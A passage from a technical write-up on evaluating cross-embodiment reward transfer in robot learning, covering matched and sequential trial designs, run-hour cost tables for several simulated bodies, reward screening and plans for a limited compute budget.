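Testing both policies from the same starting positions reduces the number of attempts needed. Abuelsamen calculates that distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 57 matched pairs of attempts if the two policies get different outcomes from 30% of the starting positions, compared with 93 attempts per policy without matching. Matching takes no extra work in a simulator. On real robots, the order of the trials and the evaluators' expectations also affect the results. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*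 (TRI LBM Team, 2025) used blind, randomised trials to control for both.

Sequential tests need fewer attempts because they check the evidence as it arrives and stop once it is strong enough. The stopping rule must be designed for repeated checks, since checking an ordinary test repeatedly produces false alarms. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to partial-credit scores, such as the fraction of blocks in the zone. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), this can reduce the evaluation burden by up to 70% compared with a fixed number of trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark where robots do several jobs without a reset, adds that such tests must account for dependence between jobs in the same run.

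These methods reduce the number of episodes, which already took the least compute of any part of a retraining test in simulation. They do little to reduce the number of training runs or bodies. The *Dexterous Robotic Hands* survey addresses the wider claim: it proposes a minimum record for an evaluation that includes the held-out hands and any possible overlap with training.

### What the full design costs

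Zakka and colleagues reported how long each policy took to train and evaluate, so we can estimate how long a complete test would take. The last column assumes a version of X-MAGICAL with three useful camera positions.

| Body | One seed | Five seeds | Five seeds, three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 0h27 | 2h15 | 6h45 |
| Medium stick | 1h42 | 8h30 | 25h30 |
| Short stick | 3h56 | 19h40 | 59h00 |
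| Gripper | 3h56 | 19h40 | 59h00 |
| Total | 10h01 | 50h05 | 150h15 |

These figures are run-hours for one reward. They already assume five seeds running in parallel, so 150 run-hours would take about 30 hours on the same desktop computer. Training a new encoder for each seed and held-out body would add at most 10 run-hours.

The comparison rewards add to the training time. The transferred reward and the same-body reference each need about 150 run-hours because they depend on the camera. The ground-truth reward and a control based on the robot's height don't use images, so they need only about 50 each. The total is roughly 400 run-hours, or a little over three days on that desktop. Using a generic image encoder as the control instead would raise the total to 500.

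Evaluation takes up some of this time. For the three slower bodies, each round of test episodes in XIRL adds 5,000 simulated steps, as many as the training steps between rounds. Evaluating less often during training would leave time to test the final policy on several hundred episodes, which would be more useful.

With one camera, adding a fifth body as slow as the gripper would take about 20 more run-hours per reward, while doubling the seeds on the existing four bodies would take 50 more. For a claim about new bodies, adding the fifth body also reduces the error more in the invented example at the start of this section.

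### Screening rewards and cutting the budget

Running the three-camera design for eight candidate rewards would take 1,200 run-hours before any comparison runs. Testing the rewards on recordings first can reduce this. Suppose three of the eight rank recordings no better than a clock or a generic encoder, so the tester drops them. The other five each get two short training runs on the medium stick, which take 17 run-hours in total. The best two then go through the full design on the other three bodies, which takes about 250 more run-hours and brings the total to about 267.

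The short training runs are worth the time. A run of under two hours would have shown that XIRL Mixed trained a useless policy, even though it ranked recordings fairly well.

However, the medium stick no longer counts as a held-out body after this screening, so the tester should report it separately. If the final claim is about the gripper, the screening should not use the gripper's recordings.

On present evidence, the connection between ranking recordings and training good policies is too unreliable to justify replacing some training runs with scores on recordings. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes a similar substitution for finished policies by combining a few real trials with many simulated ones. Abuelsamen reports that this reduced the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when real and simulated results were closely correlated,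 and not at all when the correlation was near zero.

If only about 50 run-hours are available, the choice of runs determines the claim. All three plans below use one camera.

| Plan | Run-hours | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Four bodies, transferred reward only, five seeds | 50 | Success on each body, but not how much of it needed transfer |
| Gripper only, with transferred, same-body and control rewards, four seeds | 47 | Transfer to the gripper |
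| Gripper and medium stick, same three rewards, three seeds | 51 | A rough comparison of an easy and a hard body |

The second plan is usually the best. It tests the most demanding body and keeps the runs needed to interpret the result, and its four seeds are enough for a permutation test to reach a p-value of 0.03. The extra cameras should be cut first, provided the claim then names the one camera used. Dropping the long stick saves almost no time, since each run takes only 27 minutes, but such an easy body should never replace the gripper.
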